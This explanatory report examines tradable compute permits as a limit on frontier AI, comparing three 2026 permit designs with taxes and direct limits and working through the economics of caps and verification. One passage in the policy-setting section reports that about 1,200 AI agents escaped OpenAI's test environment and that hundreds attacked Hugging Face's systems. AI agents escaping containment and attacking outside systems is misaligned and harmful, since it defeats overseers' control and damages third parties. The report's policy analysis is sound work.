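# Tradable Compute Permits for Frontier AI: Can a Market-Based Limit Be Understood, Checked and Trusted?

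## What compute permits are and what it would mean to trust them

A compute permit would give an AI developer the right to use a stated amount of computing power. A regulator would set a total for some period, perhaps a year, issue permits that add up to it, and let developers buy and sell them. Governments have run similar markets for pollution, and a few writers have proposed one for AI, but none appears to exist yet.

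"Compute" means computing power. AI developers use it mainly for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model by processing a very large body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, whether from paying customers or the developer's own researchers. A single training run takes a huge amount of compute, but inference also adds up because many copies of the finished model can run at once.

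Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The other common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use, or reserved, for one hour. A chip that could do 10^15 operations a second at full speed, but manages 40 percent of that in practice, does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^25 operations would then need about 7 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 such chips. At 20 percent, the run would take twice as many GPU-hours but the same number of FLOP. Unlike a permit in FLOP, a permit in GPU-hours therefore rewards a company for keeping its chips busy.

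### Why regulators look at compute

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The argument most people now use for singling out compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, and the owner still has the original, but a chip is a physical object that can't be copied this way.

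From this they drew four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to provide them, and they are quantifiable. Their supply is also concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that fabrication needs, so a regulator who wants to count chips can start with a short list of companies.

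Compute also matters more than it used to. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write that the amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. They suggested that one or more governments might buy a large reserve of compute and release more or less of it to change the overall pace of AI progress. A cap with permits is another way to control the amount of compute in use. Neither document endorses such a cap, and the contributors to the longer report disagreed considerably about which of its ideas they would want adopted.

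A permit market would depend most on the claim that compute is easy to measure, report and verify. Heim and colleagues support this claim with figures for how many operations a second a chip can perform and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. But enforcing permits requires measuring how much computation a chip actually did, for whom, and sometimes for what purpose, which is much harder than measuring its capacity.

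Withholding chips also leaves gaps. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still use restricted chips by renting time on them in overseas data centres. The US Commerce Department did not move to address that loophole until 16 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Compute may not track danger. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Training it took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A compute rule strict enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would catch many harmless ones. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any time will still come from the few developers with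 the most compute, as long as more compute keeps producing more capability. This supports a rule aimed at the frontier but does little for one meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach forever.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a different objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that capability and risk increasingly depend on the software around a model and the compute used to run it, so a rule based on training compute may quickly become outdated. They would regulate the large companies that build frontier AI, meaning AI at or near the highest current capability. Their objection applies to permits that cover only training. A permit scheme that counted all the compute a company uses in a year would avoid part of the objection, but it would require counting much more.

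### A cap, a tax and a direct limit

Suppose that without a limit, three developers would use 60, 30 and 30 units of compute in a year, and the regulator wants to cut the total from 120 to 90.

With a cap and tradable permits, the regulator issues 90 permits, perhaps 30 to each company. The largest company can buy more from the other two if it pays their price. The total stays at 90 whatever they agree, provided the counting is honest.

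Under a compute tax, the regulator charges a fee for each unit of compute but doesn't limit the total. Each company decides how much to use at that price, so the total might be 90 units or 110, and the regulator finds out only afterwards.

With a direct limit, each of the three companies may use at most 30 units and can't sell what it leaves unused. The total can't exceed 90, but a company with a better use for a thirty-first unit can't get it. A direct limit can also apply to the size of each training run. This doesn't cap total use, because a company may do as many smaller runs as it likes.

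People often confuse all three with the compute thresholds in present law. A threshold is an amount of training compute above which a company has legal duties, such as filing reports or testing a model. It determines who has to comply but doesn't limit how much anyone computes. Some bills set the threshold in dollars instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the means to shut their systems down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

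A permit market also differs from a market in compute itself. Companies already rent chips by the hour, and a contract can fix the price of that time in advance. In a permit market, companies would trade permission to use chips, so a company could own every chip it needs and still lack the permits to run them.

### Three questions about legibility

A scheme is legible only if an outsider can state the rule, check who complied, and judge whether the rule worked. Whether they can do so depends on whether they are a regulator, who can demand records and send inspectors, or a member of the public, who has only published information.

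The rule fits in one sentence that a voter can repeat: "Frontier developers may together use this much compute this year." The regulator also needs definitions that settle which chips count, whether inference counts, and who is responsible for a rented data centre. The public version can be no better than these definitions, which might run to hundreds of pages.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides checking compliance into two tasks. An auditor must confirm that the compute it can see went where the company claims, and that there is no compute it can't see. A company could cheat by misreporting how it used its compute or by hiding some of it. A regulator with enough access could check for both, but the public can't check for either and has to trust whoever did.

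For most people, trusting a permit scheme would mean trusting its auditors, so it matters who picks them and who pays them. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative on plans to slow AI, questions the independence of the favoured evaluators and argues that onerous rules would protect established companies from newcomers. The piece is not about permit schemes, but its complaint would also apply to one, because permits are worth money and someone has to decide who gets the first batch.

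Judging whether the rule worked is the hardest of the three, for regulators as well as outsiders. Perfect compliance proves little if the regulator issued more permits than companies would have used anyway. A constant cap also limits capability less as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer in the third year could do what would have taken four times its allowance in the first. The published total would stay the same while the models got much stronger. To judge the rule's effect, an outsider needs to measure capability as well as compute, and to estimate what would have happened without a cap.

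A simple rule is not necessarily a good one. "No training run above 10^25 operations" is about as simple as a rule can get, but a developer could stay under the limit and run a smaller model for longer on each request, or keep improving its methods until the limit is lifted. Lifland calls the second result a "software overhang", in which unused improvements accumulate and could cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes.

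Lifland would rather limit research itself, for example by letting a company use at most 10 percent of its compute for AI research and development. This limit is direct and can also be stated in one sentence, but enforcing it requires telling research apart from other uses of compute. A company could have the model it sells to customers, or a rival's model, do the research and then use the results internally. To close those gaps, an auditor would have to classify workloads from confidential records, and each gap closed would make the rule harder for the public to check.

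A risk multiplier raises or lowers the number of permits a developer needs per unit of compute, according to how dangerous the work seems. In principle, this stops a company from putting all its permits into the riskiest projects. But outsiders couldn't work out how many permits the company owed without seeing the risk assessment, and the company would know more about that assessment than anyone else. The rule might be robust, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

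A rule can sometimes be both simple and robust. For example, a rule that counted every AI chip a company controls, whatever its use, would be short and hard to evade. But it would have a serious drawback: a company would need as many permits for a chip that answers customers' questions as for one that helps build its next model.

### The policy setting in December 2026

The argument over slowing AI down moved into national politics in the summer of 2026. In July about 1,200 AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step human direction, escaped OpenAI's closed test environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. These figures come from *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers must improve their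 models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump disagreed, calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating the time at which AI above a specified capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says nobody knows what pacing would look like in practice, and distinguishes limits on inputs, such as compute, from delays in releasing finished models. Permits limit inputs, whereas release delays still let capabilities grow inside the company.

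Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down either. Holland & Knight warn that US antitrust law may treat such a pact between competitors as an agreement to restrict output. If a statute set the cap, lawmakers would make that decision instead of the companies.

So far the government has produced something much weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None sets a limit on speed or compute. The Accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both honour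 it without giving the public results it could compare.

No bill or official proposal for tradable compute permits had surfaced in US news coverage by early December 2026, though a proposal in the European Union, Britain or China might have attracted little American notice. The US bills under discussion use other tools. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter is permission to operate at all. It isn't issued in quantities, and the framework doesn't provide for trading it.

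The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a limit on compute. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would pause training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that took 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place. While it lasted, the pause would limit each system directly, with nothing to trade. The bill is not law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, as Lau and colleagues report, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

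On 30 November, Amodei (2026), the best-known advocate of pacing, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. From the account in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he seems to prefer blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety to capping compute. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values for them, so outsiders cannot yet state the rule or check who has followed it.

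## The permit designs proposed so far

At least three designs for compute permits appeared in 2026, and each goes further than Amodei's principles by specifying what a regulator would count. One covers large training runs, another inference for customers, and a third the building of chips and robots.

### Permits weighted by risk

The design aimed most directly at frontier AI comes from Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. His February 2026 article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the compute used in "high-stakes" training runs. The article is on the World Economic Forum's website, but the views are his own. His profile there lists tradable compute permits among his research subjects, though he doesn't appear to have published a fuller design.

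The regulator first decides which training runs are high-stakes, based on the compute they need and other signs of capability. It then caps the total compute for these runs over a set period, and developers obtain permits under that cap. The cap excludes smaller training runs and all inference. Christoph gives no figures for the threshold, the cap or the length of the period.

Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and how easily people could misuse its models, and their findings would raise or lower its risk multiplier. For a run that uses 40 units of compute, a developer would need 20 permits with a multiplier of 0.5 and 60 with a multiplier of 1.5. If permits cost $10 million each, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.5 would save the developer $400 million, so it would have a reason to spend up to that much on better safeguards. Christoph wants companies to be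 able to reduce their permit costs by improving safety, since at present they can mostly choose how much to spend on it.

He would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, so that cheating costs more than complying even though the regulator doesn't watch every run as it happens. If audits catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times what the company saved, so a company that skipped $50 million worth of permits would have to face a fine above $500 million. The fine would need to be far higher if there were no permits left to buy, because the cheat would then gain the whole value of a run it couldn't otherwise have done. Random audits of declared runs also wouldn't find undeclared ones.

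It's unclear when the evaluation would happen. A company needs permits to train a model, but evaluators can't fully test the model until it exists. They could set the multiplier beforehand from the company's plans and past record, but that would involve a lot of guessing. Or the company could train first and hand over permits at the end of the period, as power plants do in carbon markets. But a poor result would leave it owing permits for compute it had already used, possibly when nobody had any to sell.

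### What a risk-weighted cap limits

Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits. If every multiplier is 1, they cover 100 units of compute. If every multiplier then falls to 0.5, the same 100 permits cover 200 units.

So the scheme caps compute multiplied by assessed risk, not compute alone. A regulator might well prefer this, because if the multipliers are right, 200 units of the safer work carry the same risk as 100 units of the more dangerous work. But if the evaluators underestimate the risk, the limit loosens and the number of permits doesn't show it.

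Trading also changes the total compute allowed. If two companies have 50 permits each, the one with a multiplier of 0.5 can use 100 units of compute and the one with 1.5 can use about 33, for a total of about 133. If the riskier company then sells ten permits to the safer one, it gives up about 7 units and the buyer gains 20, so the total rises to about 147 although neither multiplier has changed. The trade moves compute toward the company with better safeguards, as Christoph intends, but nobody can tell in advance how much compute the 100 permits will allow.

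If the regulator published each company's compute and multiplier, anyone could check the multiplication, but they couldn't check whether the multiplier was right. Some of the evidence behind the multipliers shouldn't be public, such as the results of tests for help with making biological weapons. The regulator could see this evidence but would still have to rely on the evaluators' judgment. One of Christoph's main arguments for regulating compute is that it is a physical quantity, whereas rules about capabilities depend on subjective judgments. The multiplier weakens this argument by bringing those judgments back. He compares his permits to bank capital rules, which also use risk weights, and he accepts that banks can game those rules.

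The regulator could keep a firm limit on compute in at least two ways. It could rescale the multipliers so that their compute-weighted average is always 1. If every company then became safer by the same amount, no company's obligation would change, and the 100 permits would still cover 100 units. However, a company would gain only by being safer than its rivals, which would discourage it from sharing a good safety method with them. The regulator could also add a second ceiling, such as 120 units of total compute, whatever the multipliers are. This would preserve the incentive to improve until total compute reached the ceiling, and it would give the public one number it can understand.

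### Permits for inference only

Another 2026 proposal would cap the inference that companies do for consumers and leave training uncapped. It aims to make AI more efficient and reduce its emissions. Its designers feared that a cap on all AI computing would be unrealistic and would harm research.

A governing body would give free yearly allowances to every company that does more than a set amount of computation. The allowances are for power, for example ten allowances of one megawatt each. A company could use them, sell them or save them for a later year, and would face heavy penalties if it used more than it held. The formula for each company's allowances is

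A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output, measured in FLOP. B is a benchmark for how much power a FLOP should take, and C is an "assistance factor" that the governing body sets for each company. If E is the power the company actually uses per FLOP, its allowances, A, let it perform F = A/E operations. If a company has an output of 100, B and C are both 1, and it uses 0.8 units of power per operation, its allowances cover 125 operations and it can sell the surplus. If it uses 1.25 units, they cover only 80, and it has to buy more allowances or perform fewer operations.

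A yearly allowance of ten megawatts is ambiguous. A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, so the allowance could limit either the average power over the year or the power drawn at any moment. Power is also only a rough guide to emissions, because a megawatt from a solar farm counts the same against the allowance as one from a coal plant.

The biggest companies might well be the main sellers of allowances, although one claimed advantage of the design is that small, efficient companies could earn money this way. Companies below the size threshold wouldn't get any allowances to sell. Above the threshold, the formula gives out allowances in proportion to output. If two companies each beat the benchmark by 20 percent, but one did a hundred times as much computing, that company would have a far larger surplus to sell. The biggest companies can also afford the newest chips, which tend to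 use less power per operation.

This scheme would do little to slow frontier development, and it wasn't designed to. A company short of allowances could move its chips from serving customers to training new models or running AI agents that do research inside the company. By contrast, to pace development within the United States, AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 percent, to serve outside customers, and perhaps another 25 percent for safety research that they would have to publish. That leaves 5 percent for everything else. But since these are shares, a company that doubled its chips could also double the compute it uses for everything else.

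### What the inference model proves

The inference proposal includes a mathematical proof that companies would use less compute under the scheme. In the model, a company chooses x, the amount of inference compute it uses in a year, in arbitrary units. More compute improves performance by shrinking a loss equal to 1/x^k, where k determines how fast the loss falls. Each unit of compute costs a, which covers things like electricity and cooling. The company picks the x that makes

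−1/x^k − ax

as large as possible. One more unit of compute reduces the loss by about k/x^(k+1). The company keeps adding compute until this gain has fallen to a, which happens at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

The scheme adds permits with a price of b each. A company with permits for F units can sell the F − x that it doesn't use, or buy the difference if it wants to use more. It now maximises

−1/x^k − ax + b(F − x).

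An extra unit of compute now costs a + b, because the company either has to buy a permit for it or loses the chance to sell one. Its best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.07, or by about 29 percent.

The number of permits, F, doesn't affect the company's choice of x, because the company receives bF whatever it does. In the model, a regulator that gave each company a thousand permits would get the same result as one that gave each company five.

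This happens because the model assumes a permit price, b, instead of working one out. It couldn't happen in a real market, where a flood of permits would push the price down. In the proposal's examples, b is either fixed at 0.01 or set to the square root of a, and a company can buy or sell as many permits as it likes at that price. The theorem therefore describes a tax of b on each unit of compute, with a fixed payment of bF back to the company.

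Suppose the companies in the market are identical and each receives F permits. Every sale needs a buyer, so each company ends up using its own permits, and the regulator's choice of F determines the result. The price is k/F^(k+1) − a, or zero if that is negative. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the price is 0.03 at five permits each and 0.01 at 7.07. At ten or more, the price is zero and the scheme has no effect.

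The proposal also argues that companies could be better off under the scheme if they receive enough permits. At a fixed price of 0.01, this is true when the number received, F, is above about 8.28. But a company with that many permits would use 7.07 and sell the rest, and if every company were selling, none would find a buyer. For the companies as a group, permit payments cancel out, and each company uses an amount of compute it wouldn't have chosen without the scheme. So some companies can gain, but only if others lose more. The model doesn't count any public benefit from lower emissions, which is the best reason for having the scheme.

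### When more computing earns more permits

The theorem treats F as fixed, but the allocation formula doesn't. O is the company's own computation, so a company that computes more gets more allowances. The proposal points to European practice, which uses a rolling two-year average of output. The effect is easiest to see without the delay, so let O equal x. Then F = xBC/E, and the company maximises

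−1/x^k − ax + bx(BC/E − 1).

The cost of an extra unit is now a + b(1 − BC/E). This result isn't in the proposal, but it follows from substituting the proposal's allocation formula into its model.

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01 as before, a company with BC/E = 0.8 uses 9.13 units, compared with 10 without the scheme. At BC/E = 1 it uses 10, so the permits don't change how much it computes. An efficient company with BC/E = 1.2 uses 11.2, more than it would without the scheme. Each extra unit of computing takes one permit and earns 1.2, so the company makes a small profit on permits by computing more. Averaging over two years would delay this profit and make it worth less, but the company would still gain by computing more.

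Companies would still have good reason to become more efficient, because a lower E means more permits to sell. But the total would no longer be fixed, since allowances grow with computing. The proposal predicts that the benchmark will tighten each year as companies improve. If it fell by 10 percent while output doubled, total allowances would still rise by 80 percent. The proposal contrasts cap-and-trade with credit programs, in which companies earn credits for beating a standard and total pollution can grow with the industry. Its own formula would behave much like a credit program unless the governing body also scaled everyone's allowances down to fit a fixed total.

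### Permits to build chips and robots

The most ambitious design appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the passage on permits. In that passage, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap how much compute and how many robots they produce. Permits to build compute or robots go to the highest bidders, and companies can then trade them freely. The government pays the auction proceeds to its citizens as a dividend.

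*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, reports that production may grow fourfold each year. It gives the US cap in 2032 as 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s (Nvidia AI chips often used as a unit of comparison), and the price of a permit for one robot as around $200,000.

A cap that allows fourfold growth each year is very loose, since it permits a 64-fold increase in three years. Heim and colleagues reported that training compute was doubling every six months, which is also fourfold growth a year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that Plan A's cap would matter only if AI-run factories could expand much faster than the industry does today, as the scenario assumes they could.

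These permits cover building a chip, so, like a rule that counts every chip, they are simple to check but don't distinguish between uses. An inspector only has to count factory output and the hardware in a few monitored zones. Plan A needs other rules to deal with dangerous research, including one that makes companies publish their AI research.

Growiec and colleagues are interested in inequality rather than the speed of AI progress, and in that respect they find Plan A's permits equivalent to a tax on capital whose proceeds fund a basic income. The advantage they see over an ordinary tax is that companies pay before the hardware exists, which makes evasion harder, especially if inspectors watch the zones closely.

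The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there's no obvious way to divide it between the United States and China. Equal limits per person would cut into China's lead in robots, while limits based on current numbers would preserve that lead, and the United States would object. Countries would also argue about what counts as a robot. Compute is easier to define, but if the United States still had more of it, limits based on current amounts would preserve the American lead, and China would object.

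Some plans limit compute without trading. The AI Futures Project's list of ways to pace American companies includes percentage limits, absolute limits and taxes, but no permit market. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on the compute that AI companies use for internal research and development, with a progressive tax below it. The companies doing the most research would pay the highest tax rate, whereas freely tradable permits would tend to cost every company the same price per permit.

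### Auctions, free permits and moving abroad

If a regulator issues 90 permits worth $10 million each, they are worth $900 million in total. Christoph and Plan A would collect that money through auctions, whereas the inference scheme would leave it with the companies.

An auction is easier for outsiders to follow than free allocation, because the regulator can publish the bids and the price. Free allocation requires a formula, and companies will lobby over it. The inference scheme's assistance factor is particularly open to lobbying, since the governing body sets it separately for each company. Basing permits on past output also favours established companies over new ones, which have little past output.

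Auctions create a different temptation, to choose the cap that raises the most money, even though it might not be the safest one. If Plan A's government sold all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion. The scenario's dividend in 2032 is $45,000 per citizen, so voters would care a great deal about permit revenue.

The main argument for free permits is that companies might otherwise leave. In carbon markets, "leakage" means that polluters move to places with weaker rules, and the inference proposal warns of similar "AI leakage". In an example from its model, identical companies hold 7.07 permits each, at a price of 0.01. Compared with a company abroad that faces no scheme, a company that bought its permits at auction would be worse off by 0.083 in the model's units, while one that got them for free would be worse off by 0.012. Free permits therefore remove about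 85 percent of the reason to leave in this example. The rest remains because the company still has to use less compute than it would like.

For this to work, a company must lose its permits when it moves. If it could keep them, it would move and sell them. But if its permits depend on how much it computes at home, extra computing earns extra permits, which is the problem with the inference formula. The regulator could instead let a company keep its permits only if it stays, regardless of how much it computes. It would then have to decide how much of the company has to stay, since one small office shouldn't be enough.

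A rule that counts only chips within the country would be easier to avoid than one based on where customers are, because companies can serve customers from data centres abroad. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar idea for a public fund that would own shares in large companies, in which each company's contribution would depend on its domestic sales. A rule based on customers' location would work less well for training. A company could train a model abroad and then bring the finished model home, so the regulator would have to demand permits for training outside its reach.

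Christoph would deal with this partly by having groups of countries recognise each other's audits, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat the same checks. He would also spend auction revenue on auditors, testing facilities and safety work in countries that don't have them. This might give potential havens a reason to join. But governments would have to charge companies and then spend some of the money abroad, and he doesn't say how they would divide it.

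### Growth, security and surveillance

The inference proposal also addresses the objection that regulation slows growth and innovation. It cites an estimate that regulation reduced US economic growth by around 0.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2012. That figure covers rules across the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about a permit scheme for a few AI companies. The proposal responds that a scheme must reward innovation without costing small companies too much. That is a reasonable goal, but stating it doesn't show that this scheme would meet it.

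The other objection is that a country might need very large amounts of compute to keep up with its rivals, particularly if building AI with general human-level abilities requires it. The proposal states that a realistic scheme has to protect national interests. Leaving training out of the cap helps, but a country's security services and armed forces also need inference, and the proposal doesn't specify whether they would be exempt. Christoph's design is more exposed to this objection because it limits the largest training runs directly.

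Christoph acknowledges that his cap creates a danger of surveillance, because a regulator would need to monitor private computing to enforce it, and a government could use the same monitoring to watch private research. He also worries that companies could split up their runs to stay below the threshold. He calls these serious design problems but not reasons to give up, and argues that imperfect pricing still works better than none. Whether it does depends on how large the pricing errors are. If the multipliers were wrong enough to reward the riskier companies, his permits could do more harm than having no scheme.

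The surveillance worry is greater if the rules reach ordinary people's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses how Plan A would handle this. If production of consumer chips looked likely to roughly double, someone might be able to gather enough hardware to train a dangerous model unnoticed. Governments might then cap and trade consumer chips as well, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or leave redesigned chips unlimited and cap the rest. Redesigned chips would be better for privacy because nobody would need to track who owned them, but people would have to trust that the redesign worked and did nothing else.

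| Design | What is capped | Who gets permits | How they are allocated | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs, multiplied by assessed risk | Developers doing those runs | Auction, then trading | Permits issued and auction prices, if published. Total compute only if the regulator also publishes each company's compute or multiplier. The multipliers themselves would need confidential evidence. |
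| Inference-only scheme | Power used for consumer inference, though the total can grow with output | Companies above a size threshold | Free, by A = O × B × C, then trading | The formula and, if published, its inputs. Electricity meters show a data centre's total power, but not how much went to inference. |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Production of compute and robots, with fourfold growth allowed each year | Companies that build either | Auction within each country's share, then trading | Auction results and the published cap. Inspectors could count chips and robots in the zones, but hidden factories would be harder to rule out. |

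## Permits, taxes and direct limits in economic theory

Economists have compared caps, taxes and direct limits since the early 1970s, mostly as ways to control pollution. The case for trading permits starts from the fact that cutting back costs some companies more than others.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each plan to use 10 units of compute in a year, and the regulator wants the total to be 12, so together they must give up 8 units. Giving up a units costs A a²/2, and giving up b units costs B 3b²/2. The same cut costs B three times as much as A, perhaps because B has more customers waiting.

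If the regulator limits each company to 6 units, each gives up 4. That costs A 8 and B 24, for a total of 32. Giving up the fourth unit costs A 4 and B 12, so B would pay A to give up more in its place.

Suppose each company starts with 6 permits and can trade them. When A has given up a units, giving up another loses it a, so it sells permits as long as the price is above a. When B has given up b units, another unit is worth 3b to it, so it buys permits as long as the price is below 3b. They stop trading when a = 3b. Since a + b = 8, A gives up 6 units and uses 4, B gives up 2 and uses 8, and the price is 6. The cuts cost A 18 and B 6, for a total of 24, compared with 32 under equal limits. B also pays A 12 for two permits, so A ends up 2 better off than under equal limits and B ends up 6 better off.

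A tax of 6 per unit gives the same result. Each company cuts its use until cutting another unit would cost more than 6, so A uses 4 units and B uses 8. They pay 72 in tax on those 12 units, which is what an auction of the permits would have raised. But the regulator can only set the tax that limits use to 12 units if it knows both companies' costs, whereas with permits it sets the total directly and trading sets the price.

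Two real companies would probably haggle rather than settle at 6. These cost formulas leave out a developer's fear of falling behind its rival and the harm that the limit is supposed to prevent.

### When a bigger run does more harm

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so the harm doesn't depend on who holds the permits. Compute may be different. One very large training run might produce a model that can do dangerous things no earlier model could, while ten runs a tenth of the size might produce ten models much like existing ones. In the example, trade kept the total at 12 units but raised the largest user's compute from 6 units to 8.

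Suppose each company puts all its compute into one run, and a run of x units does kx² of expected harm. Equal limits of 6 units each lead to expected harm of 36k + 36k = 72k. If trading changes the split to 4 and 8 units, the expected harm rises to 16k + 64k = 80k. Trading saves the companies 8 but adds 8k of expected harm for everyone else, so the added harm exceeds the saving if k is above 1. If harm were simply proportional to compute, 12 units would do the same harm however the companies divided them, and the saving of 8 would be a clear gain.

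The square is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real relationship between run size and harm. Heim and colleagues argue that the most capable models come from the developers with the most compute, which suggests that large runs matter more, though their example of AlphaFold 2 shows that a small run can also produce a powerful model. Harm also depends on how a company divides its compute among runs. If B spent its 8 units on eight one-unit runs, the harm in this example would be 8k, far less than the 36k from a single run of 6 units.

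### Permits for pollution that depends on place

Economists faced a similar problem with soot and sulphur dioxide, which do more harm in some places than others. W. David Montgomery worked out a solution in his 1972 article *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs*. He started with an air quality standard for each place and a figure for how much each factory's emissions affect the air there.

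Suppose a kilogram of soot from a factory beside a town adds 1 unit to the town's pollution, and a kilogram from a distant factory adds 0.25. If each permit allows one kilogram of soot, the distant factory can sell 100 permits to the nearby one. Total soot stays the same, but the town's pollution rises by 75 units. Each of Montgomery's permits instead allows one unit of pollution in the town. The distant factory then needs 25 permits to emit 100 kilograms, and if it sells them, the nearby factory can emit only 25 kilograms more.

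He proved that such a market can meet every standard at the lowest total cost, no matter who gets the permits at first. But a factory needs a different kind of permit for each place it affects. Twenty monitoring points would mean twenty markets, and some would have hardly any traders.

For compute, the closest counterpart would be to require more permits per unit of compute for larger runs. If the number of permits rose with the square of the run's size, a run of 4 units would need 16 permits and a run of 8 would need 64. But a developer can change the size of its runs more easily than a factory can move, and it could halve the permits it needs by presenting a run of 8 as two runs of 4. Engineers can also measure how soot spreads, but they have no comparable way to measure how risk grows with the size of a run.

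A cruder solution is to keep ordinary permits and add a ceiling on each run. Suppose the total is still 12, no run may exceed 7, and each company does one run. B can now buy only one permit, so A uses 5 units and B uses 7.

| Rule | A's run | B's run | Cost of the cuts | Harm if k = 1 | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 6 | 6 | 32 | 72 | 104 |
| Cap with trading | 4 | 8 | 24 | 80 | 104 |
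| Cap with trading, no run above 7 | 5 | 7 | 26 | 74 | 100 |

With these numbers, the ceiling gives up a little of the saving from trade but avoids most of the extra harm. Its weakness is that companies could split up their runs to stay below it, a problem Christoph also saw in his threshold. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, call size cutoffs for taxes brittle for much the same reason.

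### Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps

The tax of 6 worked because the regulator knew what cutting back would cost. Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* compares taxes and caps when the regulator does not know this cost.

In his model, the regulator has to fix either a tax or a total in advance. The companies then find out their costs and respond. Applied to compute, the benefit of giving up a unit is the harm it avoids, and the cost is what the companies lose. The result depends on two slopes:

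- c is how quickly the cost of giving up one more unit rises as the companies give up more.
- b is how quickly the benefit of giving up one more unit falls.

The regulator knows both slopes but may be wrong about how high the costs are. If the variance of that error is σ², the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

With σ² = 4 and c = 2, this is +0.5 when b = 1, so the tax is better, and −1 when b = 4, so the cap is better.

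Suppose the regulator expects the last unit of reduction to cost 10 and be worth 10. It sets a tax of 10, or a cap that should have the same effect. That unit turns out to cost 12. Under the cap, the companies must still make the whole reduction. Under the tax, they cut one unit less, which brings the cost of their last unit back down to 10.

Cutting one unit less than planned saves the companies 11, the average of 12 and 10. The public's loss depends on b. If b = 1, the missing unit would have been worth 10.5, so society gains 0.5 from the flexibility. If b = 4, it would have been worth 12, so society loses 1. The gain or loss is the same when the cost turns out to be 8 and the companies cut one unit more than planned.

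So a tax does better when each extra unit of compute does about the same harm, and a cap does better when harm rises steeply beyond the target. A cap also does better when c is small, because a badly chosen tax then changes companies' compute use a lot. With c = 0.5, the same error would change their compute by 4 units instead of 1.

Greater uncertainty doesn't change whether a tax or a cap is better. Doubling σ² only doubles the advantage of the better one. This matters for AI because people sometimes argue for a cap just by pointing out how little anyone knows.

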